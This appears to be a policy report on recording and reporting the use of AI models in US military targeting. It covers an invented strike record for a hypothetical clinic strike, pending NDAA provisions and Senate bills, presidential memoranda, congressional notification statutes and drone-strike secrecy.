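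A test of material contribution comes closest to what people outside want to know, but the staff whose work is in question will usually decide what was material, and they may not know. If a model translated a call and an analyst formed a hunch from the translation, the entry might cite only the hunch. Omissions are even harder to record. If a vision model misses an ambulance, there is no output to record, only footage that someone could later run through the model again. It would help to presume that any AI output in a target's file contributed materially unless a named officer signs a reason why it did not.

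The House of Representatives' text broadly covers AI systems "intended" to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists its examples as operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target) and engagement recommendation. Because the three verbs are joined by "or", software that merely supports a decision is covered even if its influence was slight. But the word "intended" makes coverage depend on the software's purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot that an analyst used once to summarize reports might not be covered. A trigger based on actual use would cover it.

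### One strike, one record

The table below is an invented record of the hypothetical strike on the clinic that targeting staff mistook for a militia headquarters. It has the fields an investigator would need.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models and versions | Vision model, build 3.2; language model, fixed copy dated 12 January; integrator's instructions, version 41 |
| Data and its date | 40 intelligence reports, the newest to mention the militia 31 months old; drone footage from that morning; list of protected sites last refreshed 14 months earlier |
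| Request to the language model | Summarise the function of the building at these coordinates. The search tool supplied the reports' text without their dates |
| Output | One paragraph describing an "active militia headquarters" |
| Confidence | Vision model: 0.91 for "vehicle", 0.78 for "person". Language model: none given |
| Changes by people | Analyst deleted "active"; weapons specialist kept the standard civilian estimate for a headquarters |
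| Time on review | Nominating analyst 6 min 10 s; vetting analyst 2 min 5 s; lawyer 3 min 40 s; approving officer 50 s. Nobody opened a source report |
| Approver | Name, rank and the order delegating authority to approve |

With this record, an outsider can see how the clinic got onto the list, and the vendor looks better than it would without it. The language model could not have dropped the dates because it never received them; the integrator's search tool had left them out. The command had not updated its list of protected sites for over a year, during which the clinic opened. The analyst who deleted "active" seems to have had a doubt but did not follow it up, and an investigator would certainly want to ask about the deletion.

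The version recorded has to identify a fixed copy, because companies update models under an unchanged name and integrators rewrite the instructions around them. The record also needs the exact output, because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness and may answer the same request differently the next day. A confidence score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right only if testers have checked that about nine in ten detections with that score were correct in conditions like those of the strike. Language models often give no score, or will write "high confidence" when asked, which is generated text and not a measured probability.

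The time field is the easiest to collect and the one staff are most likely to dislike. It would have been revealing at the pace of the first day over Iran. If 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and have 1,000 targets to review in a day, they have 14,400 minutes (20 × 12 × 60), or a little over 14 minutes per target. If an analyst, a second analyst, a lawyer and an approving officer must all look at each target, and the 20 reviewers fill all four roles, each person gets about three and a half minutes per target.

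The average review time per target can mislead in the military's favour or against it. Suppose planners had vetted 700 of the 1,000 targets months before and needed only two minutes each to check that nothing had changed. That would leave about 43 minutes for each of the other 300, which might be enough. If the staff instead spread their time evenly, a new target would get the same 14 minutes as a radar station that had been on the list for a decade. Only a record of the time spent on each target would show which of these happened.

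### What Congress has written

Congress makes rules of this kind mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The House and Senate versions for fiscal year 2027 both deal with AI in targeting.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the version's AI provisions largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology while regulating it. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI for targeting. According to Just Security, it would require designs that let commanders and operators supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, sort systems into two tiers by the human judgement each needs, and order testing in realistic conditions. It would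 also create a central incident repository for reports on failures. Section 1653 would have the Secretary of Defense issue regulations to keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

In the House version, section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" force, and to include requirements on human responsibility, auditability and traceability. Representative Sara Jacobs sponsored both sections. Section 1524 leaves the substance of these requirements to the Pentagon, which could satisfy the traceability requirement with a log of everything in the invented record or with a line naming the software.

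An incident repository is useful, but it cannot replace a record of every strike because it contains only incidents that someone has recognised and reported. After the strike on the clinic, the damage assessment reads "headquarters destroyed", so no one files a report. Any other error that staff did not notice at the time would also be missing from the repository.

Three senators wrote clauses that come closer to requiring a record of each strike. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require systems to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" sufficient for a review after an engagement. The duty applies to autonomous weapons and to any AI capability the department acquires or operates, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Adam Schiff's *Human Authority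 in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* lists almost the same records without that qualification, and adds the name of the commander accountable for the strike. But it covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, which again raises the question of whether software on a server is part of a weapon.

Both senators ask for "decision logic", a phrase that suits older software better than a large neural network. A missile battery that fires at anything above a certain speed has logic that an engineer can write down. For a language model, a sensible regulation would read the phrase to mean the model's inputs, instructions and output. If it instead accepted the model's own explanation as the record, investigators would be relying on the kind of text that Turpin and colleagues found untrustworthy.

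Schiff's bill would hold a designated commander accountable for the system. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with operational or administrative command over it. The commander would be accountable however much the AI contributed, and so could not use the excuse that the computer chose the target. But for Maven, the commander might be a four-star general who never saw the entry, so the record needs to name both the commander and whoever approved the strike.

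Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, also in the U.S. Senate, would instead classify whole categories of AI as high-consequence, among them AI "used in support of lethal targeting decisions, including intelligence fusion or target recommendation". This would cover Maven whether or not it counts as a weapon. Before the military could deploy such an application, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that its logging and record-retention mechanisms were "sufficient" for oversight, investigation and after-action review, and that staff had documented its known limitations. The official approves the application once, so the strength of this requirement depends largely on how strictly they read "sufficient". The bill does not list what a log must contain.

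A short list of required fields in the statute, with the details left to regulation, would best fix this vagueness. Just Security notes that the Senate proposals also offer little guidance on what information staff must keep to reconstruct a decision, and that none provides for a review of civilian harm to which AI contributed. The bills barely address how much time operators have to decide. Schiff's comes closest, with a provision that testers "may" examine whether operators get long enough to exercise judgement. All three bills put their duties on the Secretary of Defense, so they would not cover a CIA drone strike unless it involved the department's systems.

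Unlike the others, Kelly's bill would include in its repository cases where AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". In most industries, such near misses are far more common than disasters and provide much of the same information. Kelly would model the reporting on aviation, where American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially and receive some protection from penalties.

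None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Senate Democrats, who objected to the Iran war, blocked the Senate version on 14 July, when a vote to take it up failed 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text.

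Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a single text. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the text could be released that week. The article covered chip exports and did not report whether sections 1647, 1653, 1502 and 1524 had survived. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and Just Security wrote in July that at least some of the AI safeguards were highly likely to become law. If negotiators keep only the repository of AI failures and the order to rewrite the directive, no US statute will define what a strike record must contain.

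### The executive's own rules

Presidents can also set rules for AI in national security without Congress, and have done so. In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) with a framework that bound the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate casualties and collateral damage before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw its use. It classed a use as "high-impact" if the model's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger rights or safety. For these uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test and monitor the AI, and train operators about automation bias.

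Each agency also had to send a yearly inventory of its high-impact AI uses to the president's national security adviser. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a required practice by finding in writing that it would, for example, unacceptably impede critical operations, but the use still had to appear in the inventory. A waiver system like this is valuable because an official must put their name to each exception.

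"Principal basis" is a narrower trigger than "material contribution". The staff who bombed the clinic could say that forty intelligence reports were the principal basis and that the model's summary was a convenience. The inventory, which went to the White House, also listed kinds of use, so a single line on summarising intelligence for targeting might cover thousands of strikes.

NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, succeeded NSM-25. Its most relevant provision for targeting orders an update to Directive 3000.09, which was due on 3 September. If the updated directive still covers only weapon systems, it will not apply to the summary of the clinic, whatever the yearly reviews find. A president can also revoke a memorandum alone, which is the best reason for Congress to require the core of the record by law.

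### Speed and secrecy

The military's first objection to such duties is that they would slow targeting. Stanley told Congress that targeting that once took weeks now takes hours. Filling in a form for each target would lose some of the time saved. The worry is reasonable if people have to do the recording. Three minutes of typing would use up about a fifth of the 14 minutes in the calculation above, when the reviewers should be looking at the building.

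Software can do nearly all of the recording instead. Maven already handles the reports, the request, the output and the clicks, and a computer can timestamp each. If each target draws on forty reports of a thousand words, the text for 1,000 targets comes to roughly 250 megabytes. An hour of drone footage takes up a couple of gigabytes, so an hour per target would add about two terabytes, a small amount for an organisation that already stores surveillance video. When there is little time, as with a truck that has just left a tunnel, the officer could add any written reasons after the strike, while the software kept its log throughout.

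Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and former chief information officer of that service, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but that he expects Congress to struggle to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. This is a good argument against writing error rates or review times into law, but a much weaker one against requiring logs, which would not stop anyone from using a better model and would provide the evidence that it was better.

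Recording changes behaviour. A lawyer who knows that the log will show 50 seconds may take five minutes, and some fleeting targets will escape as a result. Others will learn to leave the file open without reading it. Time on screen is therefore a poor measure of attention to any one target, though a whole team averaging 20 seconds is still good evidence that something is wrong. Staff may also stop writing down doubts, like the deleted "active", if prosecutors can use them. Aviation deals with this partly by keeping confidential safety reports apart from enforcement. A military version would have to let prosecutors obtain evidence of a crime, or the families of the dead would see it as a way to protect those responsible.

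The other objection is secrecy. A complete strike record would reveal sources, methods, sensor limits and officers' names, and a central store of these records would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. But the Pentagon already holds most of these facts in target files on classified networks, and a duty to keep records would not require it to publish them or show them to the vendor. The risk of a central store is a reason for each command to keep its own full logs and send the centre only an index of strikes, software versions and log locations.

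Secrecy also makes it more important to keep records for a long time. More than six years passed between the Baghdadi raid and Manson's account of Maven's part in it. None of the three senators' record clauses specifies how many years records must be kept, and a command that deleted its logs after two years would have had none left by the time that account appeared.

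## Notifying Congress

In the United States, members of Congress and their staff are usually the first people outside the executive who could read a strike record. They depend on notifications, reports the law requires the executive to send to named committees or leaders, often in secret. Congress imposed many of these duties after it found that presidents had withheld information from it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 followed the secret bombing of Cambodia, and the present rules on covert action followed the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran.

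### What the law already requires

The duties to notify Congress that could apply to a lethal operation are spread across the U.S. Code and the annual defence acts. In the table, "defence committees" means the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. The Title 10 entries follow the Code as of August 2025, except for section 130g, which Congress added in December 2025.

| Duty | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline | Required contents | Main exceptions |
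|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution (50 U.S.C. 1543) | Forces enter hostilities, enter foreign territory equipped for combat, or substantially enlarge a combat force already there | President to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | 48 hours, then at least every six months | Circumstances, legal authority, expected scope and duration | Declared war |
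| Attack reports (50 U.S.C. 1543a) | Any incident in which forces are involved in an attack or hostilities | President to the defence committees and both foreign affairs committees | 48 hours | Authority, date, place, parties, forces and mission, combatant and civilian casualties | Incidents already reported under section 1543; operations reported beforehand as authorised by statute |
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | President approves a covert action or a significant change to one | President to the intelligence committees, or to eight leaders | Before the action starts, or later "in a timely fashion" with reasons | Signed finding that names the agencies taking part and flags outside third parties | Traditional military, diplomatic and police activities |
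| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | Lethal or capture operation against specific individuals; defence of US or partner forces; rescue of captives | Secretary of Defense to the defence committees | 48 hours after | None listed | None listed |
| Sensitive cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395) | Cyber operation outside acknowledged hostilities that planners rate as medium or high risk | Same | 48 hours after | None listed | Agreed exercises; covert action |
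| Cyber weapons (10 U.S.C. 396) | Legal review of a cyber weapon; use of an approved one | Same | Quarterly for reviews; 48 hours after use | Combined results of the reviews; the fact of use | Agreed exercises; covert action |
| Changes to Directive 3000.09 (FY2024 NDAA, section 251) | Pentagon modifies the directive | Same | 30 days | Briefing on the change and the reasons for it | None |
| Waivers for autonomous weapons (10 U.S.C. 130g) | Pentagon waives a requirement of the directive | Same | 30 days | Reason, description of the weapon, expected duration | None |
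| Report on lethal autonomous weapons (FY2025 NDAA, section 1066) | The calendar | Same | 31 December each year, 2025 to 2029 | Lists of weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | None |

None of these duties requires the sender to state whether AI helped choose a target. Suppose American forces, three weeks into an undeclared war, bombed the clinic from the earlier example. The president would already have reported the war, its legal basis and its likely length. Section 1543a might require another report on the strike, unless government lawyers treated the opening report as covering it. The strike report would include civilian casualties, but it would be due within 48 hours, when the only assessment on file was "headquarters destroyed", so the civilian figure would probably be zero. The duty to report sensitive military operations would probably not apply, because the target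 was a building and not a specific person.

That duty, in section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from 2013, when Congress was arguing about drone strikes. From 2018 until the end of 2021, it excluded any operation in Afghanistan, Syria or Iraq, so it did not cover the 2019 raid on Baghdadi in Syria or the 2020 killing of Soleimani in Iraq. Maven reportedly played a part in both. The White House sent Congress a War Powers report on the Soleimani strike but classified the whole document.

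Under Section 130f, the Secretary of Defense writes the procedures for these notices and must tell the committees of any change 14 days ahead. A secretary could therefore add a line about AI to every notice without a new law. The War Powers Resolution also requires the president to supply other information that Congress requests about the use of force, though a request from Congress is harder to obtain than a letter from one senator.

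The intelligence committees have the strongest right to request information. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires agencies to give them any material they request on a covert action and to keep them informed of "significant failures". The president must also report significant new undertakings within an approved action, and a significant risk of loss of life is one factor the president must consider in deciding which undertakings qualify. But the presidential finding that authorizes a covert action has to disclose the use of third parties only if they are not government contractors. Palantir or a model vendor working under contract would not have to appear in it, and a committee that did not know a model was involved would have no reason to ask about it.

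In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may limit the finding to eight people: the top Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee and the party leaders of the two chambers (the "Gang of Eight"). Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service (2019) described limited notifications in an earlier period as oral, often cursory, and confined to a few committee leaders and one or two senior aides. An earlier version of the report, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), adds that these notifications left no written record or notes. In 2010 Congress tightened the rule for covert action. The president must now give written reasons for the limit, send the other committee members a general description, and after 180 days either give them access to the finding or renew the reasons.

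Narrow briefings work especially badly for technical subjects. In 2003 officials told Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about a secret surveillance programme and barred him from discussing it with his staff. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate what he had heard. A senator who was shown a model's error rates but could not consult staff about them would be in much the same position.

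A president can also act first and tell Congress later. In January 1986 Reagan signed a finding that authorised secret missile transfers to Iran, and he directed the CIA not to inform Congress. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), CIA director William Casey agreed with the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to give prior notice whenever an ongoing operation was to receive significant military equipment for the first time, even if no new approval was needed. Lawmakers learned of the missiles that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings. The agreement's trigger would suit AI, since a command that adopts a new model in the middle of a campaign is supplying an ongoing operation with new equipment. The agreement failed because it was informal and because Casey was already hiding the kind of transfer it covered.

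### The cyber-weapons rule

Section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code is the closest existing model for AI, because it requires notice about the weapon itself as well as the operation. Every quarter, the Secretary of Defense must send the defence committees the combined results of legal reviews of any cyber capability intended as a weapon. If the armed forces then use an approved weapon, the Secretary must notify the committees within 48 hours, however small the effect. The committees can therefore learn what lawyers concluded about a weapon before the armed forces use it, and compare the later notice with those conclusions.

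A notification trigger based on the tool is safer than one based on estimated risk, as the neighbouring rule on sensitive cyber operations shows. Under U.S. Code section 395, an operation usually counts as sensitive only if planners rate it as medium or high on at least one measure, such as collateral effects or the chance of political retaliation. A similar rule for air strikes would have missed the strike on the clinic, because the planners used the civilian estimate for a headquarters, an error that made the strike dangerous and would also have made it look low-risk.

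An AI version of the cyber rule would require a quarterly report on test results for every model used in targeting and a notice within 48 hours of a model's first use in a campaign. Congress could not simply copy the cyber rule, because the Pentagon reviews the legality of weapons, and a language model that summarises reports is not usually considered a weapon. There may therefore be no review to send, and Congress would have to require testing before it could require the results. Notice of every use is also far more practical for cyber weapons than for software that every regional command runs all day. Because the cyber notices are mostly secret, outsiders cannot tell how reliably the Pentagon sends them or whether anyone on the committees acts on them.

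### The autonomous-weapons reports

Congress has written three duties about autonomous weapons into three consecutive defence acts. *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, gives the text of the requirement to brief the defence committees on changes to Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 required an update to that directive by 3 September 2026, so if the Pentagon met the deadline, it had to brief the committees by early October. The briefing must cover what changed and why, so members may learn whether targeting software now falls under the directive, but they will not learn from it how anyone has used that software.

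The yearly report described in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* is more revealing because it must list rejected weapons as well as approved ones. It must be unclassified, which DefenseScoop (2024) noted as good for public transparency when Congress was finishing the bill, but it may have a classified annex. The Pentagon must send the report to the committees but has no duty to publish it. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

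The Pentagon must also report any waiver of the directive's requirements within 30 days, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. The Institute for Law & AI lists this among the act's notable provisions. Other provisions set up teams, task forces and committees to assess AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A waiver notice would be useful if the Pentagon hurried an autonomous drone into a war. But none of these reports would cover the use of Claude or Grok in Maven, because the Pentagon does not class Maven as an autonomous weapon.

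In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth to complain that the department had given Congress no meaningful details of how it planned to use these tools (Warren, 2026). She asked whether it used AI "as part of target selection at any stage" and how it checked the results. Three weeks before her letter, the Justice Department had told the judge in the xAI pollution case more about the subject than Warren thought the Senate had been told.

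In November, eight months after the Iran war began, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed questions lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

### How Senate staff reviewed drone strikes

Notification worked better for the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, at least for a time. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee from 2009 to 2015, wrote in a May 2012 letter to the *Los Angeles Times* that the committee received notice with key details shortly after each strike. Its staff had also held 28 monthly meetings with officials to review strike records and ask about legality, precision and the care taken to avoid civilian deaths. The next month, the newspaper reported that staff from both intelligence committees travelled to CIA headquarters to watch video of the latest strikes.

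This was much more than a notification. Staff regularly saw evidence as well as a summary, and they could question the people responsible. The CIA had to explain itself to what Bovens calls a forum, though the consequences were mostly up to the senators.

The results are harder to judge. Feinstein said in February 2013 that such strikes had typically killed fewer than ten civilians a year, based on executive-branch figures that the committee had done its utmost to verify. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, had counted at least several dozen civilian deaths a year in Pakistan alone in 2010 and 2011. Either the journalists' sources overcounted, or the committee was checking the CIA's figures against the CIA's own records and video, which would have repeated the agency's judgements about who was a civilian. The committee also struggled to obtain the legal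 opinions behind the programme. President Obama did not let its members see the opinions on killing American citizens until the day before a confirmation hearing for his nominee to run the CIA, in February 2013.

Video of a strike can also fail to reveal the error that led to it. In January 2015 a CIA strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The agency did not know they were in the building. Staff who watched the footage would have seen a compound that looked as analysts expected. Footage of the clinic would show a building and some cars. To find the error in that case, a reviewer would need the forty reports with their dates and the paragraph a model wrote from them.

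### What Congress heard about the boats

The boat strikes show how the same system works when the executive does not cooperate. According to SOFREP, a military news site, US forces hit a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, killing nine people, then fired again and killed two survivors. Two days later, Trump sent Congress a War Powers report. He later defended the second strike by saying that the survivors were trying to right the boat. At the end of October, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration had briefed only Republican senators. Lawmakers saw the video of the second strike in early December, three months after it happened and after *The Washington Post* had made it a scandal.

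Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign* lists 150 questions for officials. Three of the most basic are when they first briefed members of Congress, what they told each member, and whether they mentioned the survivors. Officials can notify Congress on time and still leave out the most important fact. None of the questions concerns AI, so even expert critics trying to be exhaustive did not ask whether software had helped pick the boats.

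A separate law requires the Pentagon to send the Armed Services committees its execute orders, which start an operation, within 15 days after the secretary issues them. The Pentagon did not do so for the boat strikes. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Air Force Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* reports that lawmakers demanded a copy of each order, and the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes* reports that they made part of Hegseth's travel budget conditional on his submitting the unedited footage. That part was a quarter of the budget, a modest penalty for withholding evidence about killings but more than any of the notification statutes in the table provides.

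Among the members who watched the video of the second strike, some Republicans thought the footage justified the strike, while Democrats called it highly disturbing. Notification cannot settle such a disagreement, but it did allow members to argue in public with some knowledge of the facts.

### Deeks's covert-action model

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who has worked on national security law in the White House, has the most developed proposal for extending notification to AI. In a 2023 Lawfare article, she suggested that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI much as it regulates covert action. Congress would define the riskiest uses, the president or a senior official would have to approve them in writing, and the executive would have to notify the relevant committees. Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) explains the reason for such oversight, which is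 that a model's workings are hard to inspect and the agency using it is closed to the public.

Parts of the covert-action statute would transfer well to lethal uses of AI. Someone senior has to sign a finding, which may not authorise an action that has already taken place. A duty to report "significant failures" would be valuable for software whose faults repeat. A right to demand documents would let committee staff ask for a model's test results without waiting for a leak. It should reassure the Pentagon that the intelligence committees cannot block an action, since under the U.S. Code their approval is not a condition for starting one.

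Presidential findings are poorly suited to the scale of AI use. A president signs few of them, while analysts may put thousands of requests a day to a model in Maven, so a written approval could only cover a type of use, such as summarising intelligence for target nominations. An approval that broad might last for years and give the committees little information about any particular war. The Gang of Eight exception would also tempt presidents to treat AI as too sensitive for the full committees. Congress should probably leave that exception out, because it excludes the staff who are best able to interpret an error rate.

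Deeks has also asked whether Congress, if it cannot limit the president's delegation of decisions to use force, can at least require the president to report it. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, an interview about her 2024 paper, she recalls that President Eisenhower delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons to seven military officials, and that more recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without their approval. She suggests that allowing a machine to start a fight may be the same kind of delegation. Presidents have signed many reporting requirements into law, often with a statement reserving a right to withhold some information, so a reporting requirement is on firmer legal ground than a ban. Her paper concerns machines that initiate force, which is rarer and graver than software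 recommending a target in a war already under way.

### Notification in the 2026 bills

In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed new notification duties for AI models among the options open to Congress. Under Senator Gillibrand's bill, the fullest version of this idea, the Secretary of Defense would have to notify the Armed Services committees at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of a category of high-consequence AI. The notice would describe the missions and kinds of target, summarise the testing, list the known limitations and safeguards, and identify the accountable people. In "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security, the secretary could instead send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation.

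A delay of that length is reasonable. The word "category" is a more serious weakness, because targeting support is a single category in the bill and the military has used AI for it for years. The Pentagon could argue that the first deployment took place long ago and that replacing Claude with Grok inside Maven required no notice. A better trigger would be the first use of each model, or of a substantially changed version, for targeting. This would have mattered in February 2026 if the Pentagon did rush Grok into Maven for the opening strikes on Iran.

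Gillibrand's bill would also require notice to the same committees within seven days of certain AI incidents. Most involve security, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its data. A strike on the wrong building is not on the list, although the secretary could add any incident that warranted timely notice. The clinic strike would probably go unreported, because the model behaved normally and the mistake came from the integrator's search tool.

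According to Just Security, the bill by Senators Coons and Reed would exempt certain systems from legal and review requirements. The exempt systems would include weapons that people supervise continuously and that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. The exemption would apply only if the Pentagon notified Congress of the intended use and Congress did not object.

Whether a chance to object gives Congress more power than notice alone depends largely on the form the objection must take. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can bind the executive only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. The Pentagon may therefore be free to ignore an objection made by committee letter, while the president can veto a joint resolution. Congress has been able to object to arms sales by joint resolution for decades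 but has never stopped one that way. The waiting period before a sale still has some value, because administrations sometimes change or delay sales to avoid a fight with Congress.

### Notice by strike, by system or by campaign

Notifying Congress of every strike in the Iran war would have required 425 notices a day by Airwars' count for US and Israeli forces, or 325 a day by Stanley's total for American forces alone. At ten minutes each, 425 notices would take staff about 71 hours to review, a full day's work for nine people. The CIA's campaign in Pakistan produced roughly 120 strikes in 2010, its peak year, or ten a month for Feinstein's staff to review. At 425 a day, staff would have 12,750 a month to review, more than a thousand times as many.

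| One notice for each | Notices in a war like the one in Iran | What the committees would learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 425 a day | Place, target, reported deaths, the model used | Patterns, because of the volume |
| Model or major version used in targeting | Perhaps a few dozen a year | Test results, known faults, accountable officials | Whether anyone died |
| Campaign, with monthly totals | One, then one or two updates | Share of targets AI proposed, share staff rejected, review times, reports of civilian harm | Individual cases |

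As a rough estimate, the committees would receive 32 notices about models a year if each of the eight companies with classified agreements supplied one model for targeting and the Pentagon replaced each model four times a year. Staff could read that many properly. But a notice about a model would contain no information about the people the model helped to kill, and it could miss faults that appear only in use.

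There is a precedent for notifying Congress about whole campaigns. The U.S. Code's *Military information support operations in information environment* covers efforts to influence foreign audiences. It requires notice to the defence committees within 48 hours after the military carries out a new plan or changes the scope of an existing one, but not notice of every leaflet. For AI, the committees might learn more from campaign totals than from thousands of separate notices, because they could compare the model's tested error rate with the share of its proposals that staff accepted.

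Totals can hide a single terrible strike, so they need a supplement, such as a separate notice for any strike that leads to a credible report of civilian deaths. If one strike in a hundred led to such a report, the committees would receive about four notices a day, which is a lot but not impossible to handle. This would still leave out cases like the clinic, where nobody had yet reported the error.

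Feinstein's method could fill that gap if staff sampled the records. In the earlier example, a search-tool fault spoils one target entry in a hundred. If staff picked 300 records at random, they would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad entry (1 − 0.99^300). At an hour per record, the review would take two people about a month. Staff would have to choose the sample themselves, because officials could leave out embarrassing cases. They would also have to recognise the fault, which would be feasible if they had a record like the invented one for the clinic, which dates each report.

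Congress could receive notice of each system before its first use, totals for each campaign, and a random sample of strikes. Together, these would burden the military and Congress much less than a notice for every strike and would give the committees more information. The Pentagon would resist the sample most, because it would give outsiders the evidence as well as the summary.

### Leaks, silence and narrow readings

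Presidents usually defend late or limited notice by citing the risk of leaks. After the capture of Maduro, which officials did not disclose to Congress beforehand, Trump said that Congress tended to leak. This is a fair concern during a raid, when a leak could get soldiers killed, but it hardly applies to the notices discussed here. Notice given after a strike cannot alert the target, and notice that Maven contains a certain model reveals little more than the Pentagon's own press releases do. Test results are more sensitive, because an enemy who knew that a model failed in snow could time an attack for snowy weather, but the committees already hold similar secrets about missiles and submarines.

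A better objection to relying on Congress is that its members cannot repeat the classified information they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leak. A member who learned that a model had misidentified a school would face the same choice between silence and breaking the rules. Members have immunity for what they say in debate, but a committee can punish them by taking away their access to classified information. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release classified information over the president's objection, but it has been extremely reluctant to do so. The section 1066 report partly remedies this problem because members can openly discuss everything outside its secret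 annex.

Some members of Congress do not want such detail. Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chairman, said during the Iran war that he did not. Notices should therefore go to both parties and to cleared staff, so that one uninterested chairman cannot end the inquiry.

The most damaging problem is that the executive branch interprets the terms that trigger its own obligations. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to end hostilities within 60 days of the report to Congress unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. The 60 days for the boat strikes ran out in early November 2025. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that these strikes were not hostilities either, because the people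 on the boats could not endanger American crews. By July 2026, Just Security had counted more than 200 dead from the strikes.

This argument is harder to make under section 1543a, which applies to an "attack" as well as to hostilities, and easier under section 130f. Officials told House members that they did not need to identify the individuals aboard a boat before striking it, and a lawyer could conclude that such a strike does not target "a specific individual or individuals". A lawyer could conclude the same about a strike on a person whom a model had flagged because of his movements and whose name nobody knew.

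A notification trigger for AI that depends on judgement would invite similar readings. Officials could decide that an AI summary was not a "material" contribution, just as they decided that a bombing campaign was not "hostilities". The date a model first ran on a targeting network is much harder to reinterpret, because a system administrator can look it up.

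## Public reporting of strikes and civilian deaths

Members of Congress usually cannot repeat what they read in a secret notice, so voters and the families of the dead depend on what the government publishes. No US law requires it to publish anything about AI's part in particular strikes. The closest precedent is the American drone programme. Between 2010 and 2019, the government first refused to confirm that it had records on drone strikes, then published totals of the people it had killed, and then a new president ended that reporting.

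### Secrecy in court

The CIA began killing people with drones in Pakistan in 2004. For years officials discussed the strikes mostly in anonymous briefings, and outsiders could not check their public statements. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, claimed that drones had not caused a "single collateral death" in almost a year. Leaked documents later showed that the CIA had recorded at least one civilian death that April, according to Reprieve, a British legal charity.

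In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for its records on drone strikes under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents but lets agencies withhold properly classified ones. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any, which lawyers call a Glomar response. In March 2013 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the reply in *ACLU v. CIA*. Obama, Brennan and a former CIA director had all spoken publicly about drone strikes, so the judges found it implausible that the agency had no documents on them. The CIA then admitted that it had records, but in 2016 the same court let it keep them secret.

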